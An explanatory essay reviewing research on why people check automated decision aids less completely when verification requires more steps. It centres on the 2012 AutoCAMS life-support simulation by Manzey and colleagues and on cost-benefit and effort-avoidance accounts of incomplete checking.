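# Why people check automated advice less completely when the check is more complex

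## Automated advice and the job of checking it

Automated decision aids are programs that diagnose a problem or recommend an action and leave a person to decide whether to accept the advice. Car navigation is a familiar example, and others are used in control rooms, cockpits and hospitals. Suppose an operator is supervising the life-support system of a space capsule when an alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis of a blocked valve in the oxygen supply. The operator can order the repair immediately, or first open the readings for the tank level and the valve flow to see whether they fit a blockage. The aid has been right every time so far, and the oxygen level may be drifting out of its target range while the operator checks.

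Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, put engineering students in roughly this position in a laboratory simulation. They found that students completed a modestly smaller share of the necessary checks before acting when checking required more readings, and the smallest share when it also required test interventions in the system. A smaller share does not necessarily mean less work. Someone who completes three of four steps has done more than someone who completes two of two, but has left the diagnosis unsettled.

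The experimenters in that study told participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair. Participants could always get the information they needed to do this, but tank levels, valve flows and history graphs stayed hidden until they clicked on them, and each then remained visible for ten seconds. If participants ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and they had to hold the affected subsystem steady by hand until a correct repair was complete.

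### The basic terms

An operator cross-checks, or verifies, a recommendation by comparing it with independent information before acting on it. For example, the operator can open the flow reading for the valve, which comes from the system and would be the same whatever the aid displayed. Rereading the aid's message does not count as verification, however carefully the operator does it.

Complacency is monitoring or checking automation less than its possible failures warrant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh wrote about "automation-induced complacency" in 1993, in work on people supervising automated processes. In practice the term refers to behaviour rather than the self-satisfied frame of mind it describes in everyday speech, because experimenters can only observe what operators look at and when. It also requires a benchmark, since an operator who skips a reading that could not have changed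 the verdict should not be called complacent. Manzey and colleagues therefore worked out which readings each diagnosis required, then compared the operators' checking with that list.

Mosier and Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996 for decisions that rely on automatically generated advice instead of a thorough analysis of the available information. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a later, more formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition also includes two errors that can result. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as ordering a new valve when the real fault is a defective sensor. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as failing to notice that cabin pressure is falling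 because no alarm sounds. In the 2012 experiments, an alarm accompanied every fault and the aid failed only by displaying a false diagnosis, so the relevant error is commission.

Some authors use the term automation bias more loosely. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on health care, describes it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. That wording makes it easier to gather studies from different fields, but it does not separate what operators do (check too little) from what happens as a result (accept a wrong answer). Either can happen without the other. An operator who checks nothing commits no error as long as the aid is right, while someone who checks everything may still accept a false diagnosis.

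Complacency and automation bias overlap. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick observed in 1999 that a person can make a commission error by never looking for other information, or by having it and discounting it. Only the failure to look resembles complacency. Two studies that Bahner and colleagues published in 2008, using much the same life-support task, suggest that failing to look is the more common cause. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and that those who did generally had not verified the aid's diagnoses properly. Only a minority of participants made the error after checking everything necessary. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) accordingly treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both.

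### Degree of automation

Aids also differ in how much of the work they do. The usual framework, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000, divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. A machine can take over more or less of each stage. Wickens and colleagues later combined the stage and the amount of work into one concept, the degree of automation, which rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on work in a later one.

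The 2012 experiment compared three aids on this scale. A diagnosis-only aid displayed the fault and left the operator to decide what to do and do it. A diagnosis-and-advice aid also listed the actions to take, which the operator then carried out. An act-on-approval aid displayed the same diagnosis and list, then carried out the actions itself once the operator confirmed them. (The paper calls this last aid "AI support", where AI stands for action implementation, not artificial intelligence.) All three displayed the same diagnosis for a given fault, so checking whether it was right took equally long with each. An experiment can therefore vary the degree of automation separately from the length of the check.

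Earlier experiments had suggested that the degree of automation matters when advice is wrong. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues summarise, pilots had to deal with ice building up on the aircraft in flight. One aid indicated only whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, while a more automated one also recommended a response. When the advice was correct, pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than with none. When it was incorrect, they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and they did worst with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions.

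By contrast, Lorenz and colleagues found in 2002 that people working with the most automated aid in an earlier version of the life-support simulation spent more time cross-checking. But that aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed interval, so approving quickly saved no time. This makes the result hard to compare with experiments in which a fast approval finishes the task sooner.

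### Three things called complexity

The claim that people check less completely when "complexity" rises could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning does not necessarily support another.

It could be about the difficulty of the task itself, which here is finding the fault without help. *Beyond Psychometrics*, a paper on complex problem solving, distinguishes difficulty from complexity. Difficulty is statistical. An item is difficult if few people get it right, so explaining the low success rate by the item's difficulty is circular. Complexity depends on what the task demands, which an analyst can work out before anybody attempts it. In the opening block of the 2012 experiment, where everyone worked without an aid, the groups sent the right repair order first time for 81% to 87% of faults. These rates measure difficulty and don't show how many readings any particular fault required.

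Checking automation can instead mean monitoring a display for a failure that may never come. The person monitoring has no recommendation to test and no list of steps to finish. How hard this is probably depends on what other work is going on at the same time and how noticeable the failure is. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey say that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

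Complexity could also refer to the number and kind of steps needed to check whether a recommendation is right. This is verification complexity, a term used in the title of Lyell and Coiera's (2017) review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*. The 2012 result concerns this kind of complexity.

The difficulty of a task can differ greatly from the difficulty of checking it. Finding the prime factors of a large number is very hard, but anyone with a calculator can test a proposed pair by multiplying them. A navigation system's advice to leave the motorway because of a blockage ahead is easy to understand and follow, but a driver has almost no way of verifying it from behind the wheel. Research can therefore mislead if it reports only whether "complexity" mattered. For instance, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that task complexity had no effect on automation bias errors,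 contrary to what its authors expected. Whether that counts against an effect of longer checks depends on what made some prescriptions more complex than others.

### Counting the steps

The length of a check can help explain how completely people do it only if length is measured independently of their performance. Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) proposes a general model in which every task has three components: products, the acts required to produce them, and the information cues the person has to use. The model derives three dimensions of complexity from these components. The simplest, component complexity, is the number of distinct acts and cues the task requires. Researchers in fields far from process control use this measure in the same way. *Influence of virtual reality and task complexity on digital health metrics*, a study of arm and hand function, rates a peg-and-hole test with nine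 pegs as more complex than one with two, partly because it involves more actions and cues.

A cross-check fits the model well. Its product is a verdict on the aid's diagnosis. Its information cues are the system parameters, which are readings such as a tank level or a valve flow. Its acts include opening those readings and, for some faults, taking control actions, which are interventions the operator makes to see how the system responds. Control actions are necessary when two faults look alike on the gauges. Similarly, a motorist whose fuel gauge shows empty can't tell from the needle alone whether the tank is dry or the gauge is broken, but can find out by adding fuel and watching the needle.

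Manzey and colleagues graded their faults by the readings and control actions needed to check them. The least complex checks needed two readings, the middle group three or four, and the most complex two readings and two control actions. These are natural units because the operator either does or skips each one, and the computer can log it.

The number of steps does not fully explain how the experimenters graded complexity. Four readings make four steps, and so do two readings with two control actions, but they placed the second combination a grade higher, so the kind of step also mattered. Wood's other two dimensions help explain this. Coordinative complexity concerns how the parts of a task depend on one another, and dynamic complexity concerns how those relations change over time. A flow reading means much the same whether the operator takes it first or last, but a control action is informative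 only if the operator makes the right intervention, waits, and interprets the result in light of it. It seems reasonable to call that more complex, but the experiment then cannot separate the effect of extra steps from the effect of more demanding ones.

*Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, on how to define complexity in simulated control problems, argues that the total number of variables in a system is a misleading measure of complexity, because a task rarely requires a person to consider them all together. The life-support simulation has five subsystems and nine possible faults, but verifying one diagnosis takes no more than four readings. A plant with hundreds of gauges could also have very short checks. The paper would count only the cues that a person has to process in parallel. The simulation's readings probably qualify to some extent, because similar faults differ in how the readings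 relate to each other, and each reading disappears after ten seconds, so the operator has to remember one while looking at the next.

### An aid that is usually right

Most automated aids in use rarely fail, since people would not keep ones that failed often, so operators have a less obvious reason to check them. Suppose that an aid is right 99 times in 100 and a full check takes 20 seconds. Across 100 alarms, the operator spends 33 minutes checking correct diagnoses and 20 seconds checking the wrong one. The operator cannot tell in advance which alarm has the wrong diagnosis.

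Skipping the check usually does no harm. The operator approves the repair, and the outcome is the same as it would have been after a careful look, but it comes sooner. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which correct advice builds trust, trust reduces the effort that goes into checking, and the lack of bad consequences reinforces the reduction. The more reliable the aid, the longer the loop can run without interruption. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, likewise attribute occasional over-reliance to the long period of proper functioning before a first failure.

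Operators are not foolish to check incompletely. Someone who checked every output of every dependable machine would get little else done, and whether a 20-second check is worthwhile depends on how bad the rare mistake would be. But operators are still responsible for the result. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) point out in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* that clinicians who prescribe with the help of decision support must still ensure that the prescription is safe. In the life-support simulation, operators had no second aid to review the first and no supervisor to countersign the repair order. In the first of the 2012 experiments, the aid gave eighteen correct diagnoses over three blocks of work and then a false one, which operators could detect before ordering the wrong repair only by looking at the readings.

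## What operators leave out when a check needs more steps

The life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, AutoCAMS 2.0, is a small-scale version of control-room operators' work. The process is mostly automatic, and a person steps in when part of it breaks. According to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Hockey and colleagues developed the original simulation to study how stress affects people doing complex work.

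### The simulated capsule

The five subsystems control oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and each keeps its values within a target range unless something fails. All nine possible faults occur in the oxygen subsystem or in the nitrogen subsystem that maintains cabin pressure. They include valves that are blocked, leaking or stuck open, defective sensors and a defective mixer valve.

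A fault sets off a master alarm and starts a counter showing the time since the fault began. The operator has to identify the cause and choose the matching order from a repair menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to open another menu and control the affected subsystem by hand.

The readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, so the experimenters could measure checking from a log of mouse clicks alone. In a control room where the gauges are always visible, they would have needed an eye tracker. But a click takes slightly more effort than a glance, so people may skip more readings in the simulation than they would in such a room.

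Checking also took time away from operators' two side tasks. Every 60 seconds they had to look up the carbon dioxide value and enter it in a field, and an entry counted as timely only if it came within five seconds of the full minute. About twice a minute, at random, an icon appeared that they had to click as fast as possible, supposedly to test the connection with the spacecraft. An operator who took 28 seconds over a diagnosis would see about one icon on average and have a nearly even chance of a carbon dioxide entry falling due.

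### Four groups and five blocks

Fifty-six engineering students, 40 men and 16 women aged 20 to 31, took part for €70 each. None had used the simulation before. In a four-and-a-half-hour session on the first day, they learned how the subsystems work and practised identifying and managing every possible fault without an aid. They all then passed a written test on the procedures. Someone who skipped a step the next day had therefore probably learned it, although a person can pass a test and still forget a step under time pressure.

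On the second day, the experimenters randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout, and the other three each received a different aid: diagnosis-only, diagnosis-and-advice or act-on-approval. Only the act-on-approval aid also controlled the affected subsystem during the repair.

The aided groups practised with their aids for several trials, and every diagnosis during practice was correct. They knew how to check and the experimenters had warned them to do it, which makes this a fairly demanding test of whether people skip steps.

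The session then ran for five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in Block 1, which gave a baseline. The aided groups had their aids in Blocks 2, 3 and 4. Everyone worked manually again in Block 5 so that the experimenters could see whether any skills had declined. They matched the faults across blocks by type and complexity and gave all groups the same set. The false diagnosis, which up to half of each aided group followed, came with a seventh fault in Block 4.

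The checking figures below come from the eighteen correct diagnoses the aid gave before its first wrong one, so they describe how people check an aid they have never seen make a mistake.

### Defining a complete check

The benchmark for a complete check goes back to 2000, when Moray and Inagaki proposed comparing operators with an ideal sampler, a hypothetical operator who looks at as much as the situation warrants and no more. They called this sampling "eutactic". An operator who looks at less is complacent, and one who looks at more spends effort for little return.

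Manzey and colleagues put this idea into practice with a task analysis, which gave them the necessary steps for each fault and, with these, the three levels of complexity. The completeness of a check is then a simple fraction:

completeness = necessary steps carried out ÷ necessary steps

Only steps taken between the alarm and the first repair order counted toward the score, so an operator who checked the valve flow afterwards to see whether the order was right got no credit for it. Control actions counted only if the operator performed them correctly, so an incorrect action scored the same as a skipped one. Additional readings didn't change the score, so an operator who clicked on everything would have reached 100%.

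The experimenters also calculated a second score from the relevant readings, which are all those that could in principle help check a diagnosis, including the necessary ones. Bahner and colleagues had used this broader standard in their 2008 study of 23 students, with an earlier version of the simulation and an aid that gave a diagnosis and a list of actions. Their participants opened on average 60% of the relevant readings. From that figure alone, it is hard to tell whether they were careless or had learned which readings were enough to check the diagnosis and skipped the rest. With both scores, the 2012 experimenters could distinguish between these possibilities.

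### A fault worked through by hand

The 2012 article lists the kinds of fault but not the readings needed to check for each one, so the following example is invented. Like the most complex checks, it has two readings and two control actions.

The alarm comes on and the aid displays the diagnosis "oxygen valve stuck open". The operator opens the oxygen flow reading and finds it high, then opens the tank level reading and finds it falling faster than usual. Both readings fit the diagnosis, since a valve stuck open would let oxygen flow into the cabin and drain the tank.

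The flow and tank level readings also fit a different fault. If the valve were healthy but a defective oxygen sensor reported too little oxygen in the cabin, the automatic controller would hold the valve open, and both readings would look the same. An operator therefore can't distinguish the two faults using only these readings.

The operator therefore manually commands the valve to close and checks the flow again. A stuck valve would keep passing oxygen, but the flow stops, which suggests the valve works. The flow could have stopped at that moment for some other reason, so the operator commands the valve to open again, and the flow returns. The valve responds to commands in both directions, so the diagnosis is wrong and it is the sensor that needs repair.

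This check has four necessary steps. An operator who does all of them scores 100%, one who stops after closing the valve scores 75%, and one who takes only the two readings scores 50%. Although the last operator has completed half the steps, everything they have seen supports the aid, because only the two steps they skipped could have exposed the error.

In this example, the history graph for oxygen would be relevant but not necessary. It could help the operator see when the trouble started, but not whether the cause was a stuck valve or a defective sensor, since both would push the oxygen level up.

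### What the aided groups did

The aids worked as intended. Participants with an aid sent the right repair order on the first try for about 100% of the faults, while the group without one averaged 91% over the same three blocks. The aided groups were also much faster. The average time from the alarm to the correct order was 20.9 seconds with the act-on-approval aid, 28.3 seconds with the diagnosis-only aid, and 28.5 seconds with the diagnosis-and-advice aid.

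The difference of about seven and a half seconds between the aids arose because users of the act-on-approval aid accepted the diagnosis sooner. Help with the diagnosis cannot explain the difference, since all three aids displayed the same diagnosis at the same moment. Verification time, measured from the alarm to the first repair order whether or not the order was correct, supports this explanation. It was significantly shorter for users of the act-on-approval aid than for users of the diagnosis-only aid.

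The groups did not differ in how complete their checks were overall. Participants carried out 93.5% of the necessary steps on average, and this figure held steady from Block 2 to Block 4. Over the blocks, they gradually stopped opening the relevant readings, which were useful but not necessary, while still opening nearly all of the necessary ones.

Manzey and colleagues regard this as an optimisation of checking, which seems right. If they had used only the broader score, as in the 2008 study, they would have seen checking decline with experience and might have attributed it to growing complacency. The narrower score shows that people were mostly leaving out unnecessary steps. Because they still did most of the necessary steps, this experiment supports only limited claims about incomplete checking.

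When the experimenters split the necessary steps by the complexity of the check, completeness was 97.6% for the least complex checks, 93.1% for the medium ones and 91.1% for the most complex. An analysis of variance, which compares the gaps between averages with the scatter in the scores, gave F(2, 78) = 7.50 (p < .01). Differences at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in a hundred if complexity made no difference. By a standard conversion from F, complexity accounts for roughly 16% of the variation left after setting aside stable differences between participants. The team had predicted before the experiment that checking would depend on the effort it required.

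The effect of complexity also depended on the aid (F(4, 78) = 3.92, p < .01). The three groups were about equally thorough on checks of low and medium complexity, but on the most complex checks, users of the act-on-approval aid completed significantly fewer steps than the other two groups. Most of these users took the necessary readings, but they tended to omit the control actions.

In the invented example, these operators would check the flow and the tank level, find that both agree with the aid, and approve the repair without checking the valve.

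People in the act-on-approval group sometimes left out the control actions but still carried out many of them. The article gives the size of the gap only in a graph, but the overall average limits how large it can be. The three groups were equally large and together averaged 91.1% on the most complex checks. Even if the other two groups had completed every step, the act-on-approval group would have averaged about 73%. With four steps per check, its members could have omitted at most slightly more than half of the control actions. If the other two groups instead stayed at 93.1%, the average for all participants on medium checks, the act-on-approval group would have averaged about 87% and omitted roughly a quarter of the control actions.

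### Steps done and steps omitted

Operators did more work on the more complex checks even though completeness fell, as the table below shows. The necessary steps and completeness figures are from Manzey and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Complexity of the check | Necessary steps | Completeness | Steps done per check | Steps omitted, as a share of those necessary | Checks completed in full (possible range) |
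|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2 readings | 97.6% | 1.95 of 2 | 2.4% | 95.2% to 97.6% |
| Medium | 3 or 4 readings | 93.1% | 2.79 of 3, or 3.72 of 4 | 6.9% | 72.4% to 93.1% |
| Highest | 2 readings and 2 control actions | 91.1% | 3.64 of 4 | 8.9% | 64.4% to 91.1% |

Operators carried out an average of 1.95 of the two steps required in the least complex checks and 3.64 of the four required in the most complex. The average number of steps they left out per check therefore rose from 0.05 to 0.36, or from about one step in every 21 checks to about one in every three.

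Two things contribute to this increase, and only one involves a change in how careful people are. The other is that a longer check has more steps to miss. Suppose operators had missed 2.4% of steps at every level. Completeness would have stayed at 97.6%, but the share of checks that operators finish would still have fallen. If each omission is independent, an operator completes both steps of a two-step check with a probability of 0.976 × 0.976, or about 95%. The probability falls to about 91% for four steps and about 78% for ten.

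In the experiment, the omission rate per step rose 3.7-fold, from 2.4% to 8.9%. Because the check also had twice as many steps, operators omitted a little over seven times as many steps per check. Completeness is a useful score because it measures the change in this rate regardless of how long the check is. But leaving out length also makes it understate the practical consequences, since an operator needs the whole check to know whether the diagnosis is right.

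The article doesn't report how many checks operators completed, but its averages limit the figure to a range. Operators completed 64.4% of the most complex checks if every incomplete check was missing exactly one step, and 91.1% if every incomplete check was missing all its steps. Neither extreme is likely. If operators typically left out both control actions together, which is closer to the pattern in the act-on-approval group, the figure is about 82%. For the least complex checks, the range is only 95.2% to 97.6%. Operators therefore completed a smaller share of the most complex checks than of the least complex ones, whatever steps they missed, but the difference could be anywhere from about 4 to about 33 percentage points.

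The same averages could also hide differences between operators. An omission rate of 8.9% could mean that everyone occasionally skips a step, or that a few people always skip the control actions while the rest skip nothing. These cases would need different remedies. Manzey and colleagues note in their conclusions that almost all participants who had never experienced a failure of the aid neglected checking to some extent. This suggests that the omissions were fairly widespread, but it doesn't show how evenly they were distributed among participants.

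### More steps or harder steps

The medium level only adds readings, while the highest mainly replaces readings with control actions, so the steps from low to medium and from medium to high can serve as rough tests of different claims.

When only the number of readings increased, completeness fell from 97.6% to 93.1%. This is the better evidence that people check less completely when there are more things to check. The drop does not seem to depend on the aid, since the groups did not differ at either level. Most of the overall decline occurred here, before the checks involved control actions.

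When control actions replaced readings, completeness fell by only 2 more points, from 93.1% to 91.1%. Manzey and colleagues do not report a separate test of this difference. The act-on-approval group scored significantly lower than the others at the highest level, so it may account for most or all of the drop. Users of the other two aids might have checked these faults as completely as the medium ones. A cautious summary is that people missed a somewhat larger share of the steps when there were more readings to take, and that users of the act-on-approval aid also tended to leave out control actions. These results do not clearly show that checking declines steadily with complexity.

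The paper's discussion groups the levels differently, describing checking as almost complete for faults of low and medium complexity and declining for the most complex ones. This grouping emphasises the control actions, where the aids made a difference, but the larger gap in the reported averages is between the low and medium levels.

Even the comparison between low and medium complexity does not fully isolate the number of steps, because a check with four readings may also involve more complicated relations between the readings, or a gauge that people are slower to think of. Isolating the number of steps would require adding readings of equal difficulty to otherwise identical checks. Isolating the kind of step would require comparing checks with four readings, checks with two readings and two control actions, and checks with four control actions, all for comparable faults. The 2012 study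 was not designed to isolate either, as its main purpose was to compare the aids.

### How secure the finding is

The largest gap in the evidence is probably the lack of an unaided comparison, because the experimenters scored completeness only for the groups with an aid. The manual group had to find each fault rather than verify a diagnosis, but its members also needed readings and interventions, so scoring them could have shown whether they too missed more steps when faults were complex. If they did, part of the decline from 97.6% to 91.1% has nothing to do with automated advice, since people may leave out steps in any long procedure. The evidence for a difference between the aids is stronger, because the experimenters assigned the aids at random and all groups faced the same faults.

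Only 14 people used each aid, so a few participants with unusual habits could noticeably shift a group's average. This is less of a problem for the complexity effect, because all 42 aided participants worked at all three levels and could be compared with themselves. The difference between the aids at the highest level, however, depends on comparing groups of 14. After finding the interaction, the experimenters tested the groups separately at each level of complexity and found a significant difference only at the highest (F(2, 39) = 3.74, p < .04). This F corresponds to a probability of about .03, but a strict correction for running three tests would require about .017, so the difference would not be significant after correction. The interaction (p < .01) does not depend on that correction and remains the stronger evidence that the aid mattered, though a replication in a larger sample would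 be useful.

Scores close to 100% cause a different problem. Most of them bunch at the top, and a few low scores determine the average, whereas an analysis of variance assumes a more even spread. Bunching can also hide differences between groups, because nobody can score above 100%. This could explain why the aids made no difference for the simplest checks, where the average was only 2.4 points below the maximum. It doesn't explain the medium ones well, because the aids made no difference there either, even though participants had nearly as much room to differ (6.9 points) as at the highest level (8.9 points).

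Each level also contained few faults. Participants checked eighteen correct diagnoses across three levels, and the article does not report how the six faults in each block were divided among the levels. If the split was even, each participant met six faults per level, two in each block. A participant who missed a single step across all the simplest checks would then lose more than 8 points, and the 2.4% shortfall at that level would be about 12 missed steps among 42 people. At the highest level, the shortfall would be about 90 missed steps.

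More participants would not fully solve this problem. The simulation has only nine different faults, and the experimenters repeated the same types in every block, so each level of complexity includes only a few particular faults. If one of the medium faults required a reading that people easily overlook, their checks at that level would be less complete for a reason unrelated to the number of steps. A statistical test that treats participants as the only source of chance variation cannot detect this. Solving the problem would require many more faults at each level, or a second simulation with different faults.

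At the top level, some of the 8.9% could be failed attempts rather than omissions. Opening a reading takes one click and is difficult to get wrong, but participants could choose the wrong control action, and the experimenters gave no credit for that. Manzey and colleagues examined which part of the procedure participants neglected, and describe the act-on-approval group as omitting the control actions, but the published averages do not separate mistakes from omissions.

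Conditions outside the laboratory could make the effect larger or smaller. The participants had just been trained and explicitly warned, and they knew they were in an experiment, all of which probably made their checks more complete. They worked with the aid for two hours, whereas operators of real systems may go for months or years without seeing a false diagnosis. But nobody's safety depended on the oxygen in the capsule, and professional operators might take more care over interventions than students do. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory sessions compress effects that normally take much longer to develop, and that it is hard to tell how this changes the size of the effects.

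There appears to be no published direct replication of the comparison between the three levels of complexity. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) is the closest study, and it comes from the same laboratory and uses the same simulation. It is the first report of what became the second of the 2012 experiments. It reports that participants took 92.0% of the necessary steps if the aid had never failed and 97.4% if it had failed early. The 92.0% is close to the 93.5% found in the first 2012 experiment, so the general level of checking seems reproducible. But the paper does not break the scores down by the complexity of the check, and all participants used the act-on-approval aid.

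### The contrast with an aid that waits for a veto

An older experiment with a version of the same simulation seems to contradict the finding about the most automated aid. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, found that people who did not have to carry out the recovery from a fault used the opportunity to assess the fault itself. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, the less automated aid diagnosed the fault and recommended actions but left the operator to perform them. Users of the more automated aid cross-checked for longer and did better when the automation later failed completely and they had to manage alone.

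Lorenz and colleagues concluded that designers need not choose a lower level of automation to keep operators aware of the situation. Automating the recovery can free people's attention for understanding the fault, if the interface lets them sample information efficiently. But in the 2012 experiment, the users who were relieved of the most work by the aid accepted its diagnoses fastest and omitted the most control actions.

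The difference may come from the fixed interval that the 2002 aid allowed for a veto before it acted. Suppose the interval is 30 seconds (an invented figure) and an operator feels satisfied with the diagnosis after ten. The operator gains nothing by stopping then, because the aid will wait another 20 seconds anyway, and might as well open a few more readings. With the act-on-approval aid, the same operator can confirm after ten seconds and start the repair 20 seconds sooner.

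The interval also put the two groups in the 2002 experiment under different time pressure. Users of the less automated aid had to carry out the recovery by hand, so a longer check delayed the repair. Users of the more automated aid checked for longer, which could be because automation had freed their attention, as Lorenz and colleagues propose, or because checking delayed the repair only for the other group. Manzey and colleagues raise this objection and add that strong practice effects make the 2002 results harder to interpret.

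The two experiments also emphasise different measures. Operators can spend more time cross-checking without completing a larger share of the necessary steps, because they may take longer over each reading. In the 2012 results, users of the act-on-approval aid reached their decisions faster, yet their checks of low and medium complexity were as complete as those of the other groups.

It remains unclear whether people check less simply because an aid will carry out the repair, or only when approving quickly also gets the repair done sooner. An experiment could settle much of this by comparing an aid that acts as soon as the operator confirms with one that always waits for a fixed interval, using the same faults and completeness score.

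## Why the costly steps are dropped

Users of the act-on-approval aid tended to leave out control actions, which take longer than readings. This suggests that they skipped the steps that took the most time. But control actions also last long enough for another task to interrupt, and they require a skill that this group rarely had to practise. Either of these differences might also explain why users left them out.

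### What a further step is worth

A step in a check pays if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost:

chance the advice is still wrong × chance the step reveals the error × loss if the operator accepts wrong advice > cost of the step

Each reading that agrees with the aid makes it less likely that the aid is wrong, so the next step of the check is less useful than it would have been at the start.

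In an invented example, 5% of an aid's diagnoses are wrong, and accepting a wrong one wastes 200 seconds of the operator's time. The operator can take two readings, which take 1 second each and together expose 70% of the wrong diagnoses. They miss the other 30% because the real fault gives the same readings as the diagnosed one. The two readings save an average of 0.05 × 0.70 × 200 = 7 seconds and take 2, so the operator should take them.

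Suppose both readings agree with the aid. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 950 are correct and all of these pass the readings, but so do 15 of the 50 wrong ones. A diagnosis that passes therefore has a 15 in 965 chance of being wrong, or about 1.6%. The operator could find out for certain with two control actions that take 5 seconds each. Together they take 10 seconds but are worth only about 0.016 × 1 × 200, or roughly 3 seconds. An operator who compares these figures will approve the repair without the control actions, even though they are the only steps that could expose the remaining errors.

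If a wrong repair loses 1,000 seconds instead of 200, the control actions save a net 16 seconds or so on average, and the operator should carry them out. They break even at a loss of about 640 seconds. They would also break even at the original loss of 200 seconds if the aid were wrong about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

The same reasoning can explain why people finish a smaller share of longer checks even when the extra steps are no harder. Suppose a check has four readings, each of which takes 1 second and exposes half of the remaining errors. With the same 5% error rate and 200-second loss, the first reading saves an average of 5 seconds, the second 2.6, the third 1.3 and the fourth 0.65. The operator should stop after three, because the fourth takes longer than it saves. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that checks with three or four readings were done less completely than checks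 with two.

In real checks, some steps are useful only together. Manzey and colleagues explain that the relation between readings distinguishes similar faults in the simulation, so one reading may be uninformative without the other. An operator trying to save effort should then take both readings or neither, and the same applies to two control actions that are informative only together. If operators skip steps to save effort, omissions should tend to come in groups, whereas single missing steps scattered across the checks would look more like slips.

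The formula explains the difference between the aids less well. A control action took about as long with each aid, and the chance of a false diagnosis was the same. The loss was probably no smaller for users of the act-on-approval aid, because they had to control the subsystem by hand only after a wrong order, while users of the other two aids did so during every repair. By the formula, users of the act-on-approval aid had at least as much reason to test the diagnosis, but they tested it less.

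### Experiments that change the costs

An experiment with a counting task directly varied two of these quantities, the seriousness of an error and the burden of verification. Sixteen adults aged 18 to 28 and sixteen aged 65 to 74 worked with an imperfect aid and could either agree with its answer or do the counting themselves. The experimenters measured reliance as the percentage of trials in which participants agreed with the aid without counting.

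Participants relied on the aid less when errors led to larger losses, as the formula predicts. But they reportedly relied on it more when the verification cost was lower, although a lower cost should lead people to check more and rely less. The experiment therefore supports the formula's prediction about losses but not its prediction about the cost of a step. Younger adults adjusted their behaviour to the costs more than older adults did, and participants tended to rely on the aid too little overall. Maze experiments with a simulated AI assistant support the formula better, since over-reliance there depended on the difficulty of the task and of the AI's explanations as well as on payment.

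People may also avoid a step because it takes mental effort, even when it takes no extra time. Kool, McGuire and colleagues tested this in 2010 with the demand selection task. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, a comparison of ways to measure effort, describes the procedure. Participants judge digits either by their size or by whether they are odd or even, and they repeatedly choose between two options. One option makes them switch between the two judgements more often, which is more demanding. The experimenters do not tell participants about the difference or reward them for choosing either option, yet participants tend to avoid the demanding one.

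Later experiments measured how strong this tendency is. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the less demanding option 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the preference is reliable but far from absolute. People with higher IQ scores avoided the demanding option slightly more, so the avoidance can't simply reflect an inability to do the harder task. But participants were also a little more accurate with the easy option (95% against 93%), so some may have been avoiding mistakes instead of effort. The preference was stronger in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, where participants chose to use a colour cue instead of making a more laborious judgement of number on about 87% of trials.

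People seem to care less about mental effort when the options require similar amounts of it. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports two experiments in which people chose between tasks whose demands were similar but measurably different. Participants were largely indifferent, and some preferred the harder task.

If operators behave like this, they should mind a control action much more than a reading, but hardly care whether a check has three readings or four. That would explain why users of the act-on-approval aid left out control actions, but not why most of the fall in completeness came when only the number of readings increased. The falling value of each further reading better explains that part of the decline.

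How much effort people make also depends on what they stand to gain. In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (2026), people choosing a film put in little effort when all the options were attractive, and more when the options were less appealing and a good one was worth finding. The paper interprets this as a reasonable adaptation rather than laziness. An operator with a highly reliable aid is in a similar position to someone choosing among good films, because a choice made without further thought will almost always turn out well.

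The cost-benefit account is more defensible if it claims only that people adjust their checking in roughly the right direction when stakes or effort change, not that they calculate the best amount. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) had 127 people perform a signal detection task, in which they had to tell signals from noise, with and without a diagnostic aid. It starts from the observation that people with such aids typically perform below the best possible level because they use the aid too little. According to its subtitle, people also use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. The counting experiment also showed under-reliance. People may err in either direction, so incomplete checking in one setting is compatible with excessive checking in another.

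### When skipping has no consequences

The feedback loop of trust and reduced checking that Manzey and colleagues describe resembles what Luedtke and Moebus (2005) called learned carelessness. Both learned carelessness and the cost-benefit account predict that people will drop the most time-consuming step first, because skipping it saves the most time. But carelessness has to be learned, so it should grow with the number of correct diagnoses and shrink after the aid fails.

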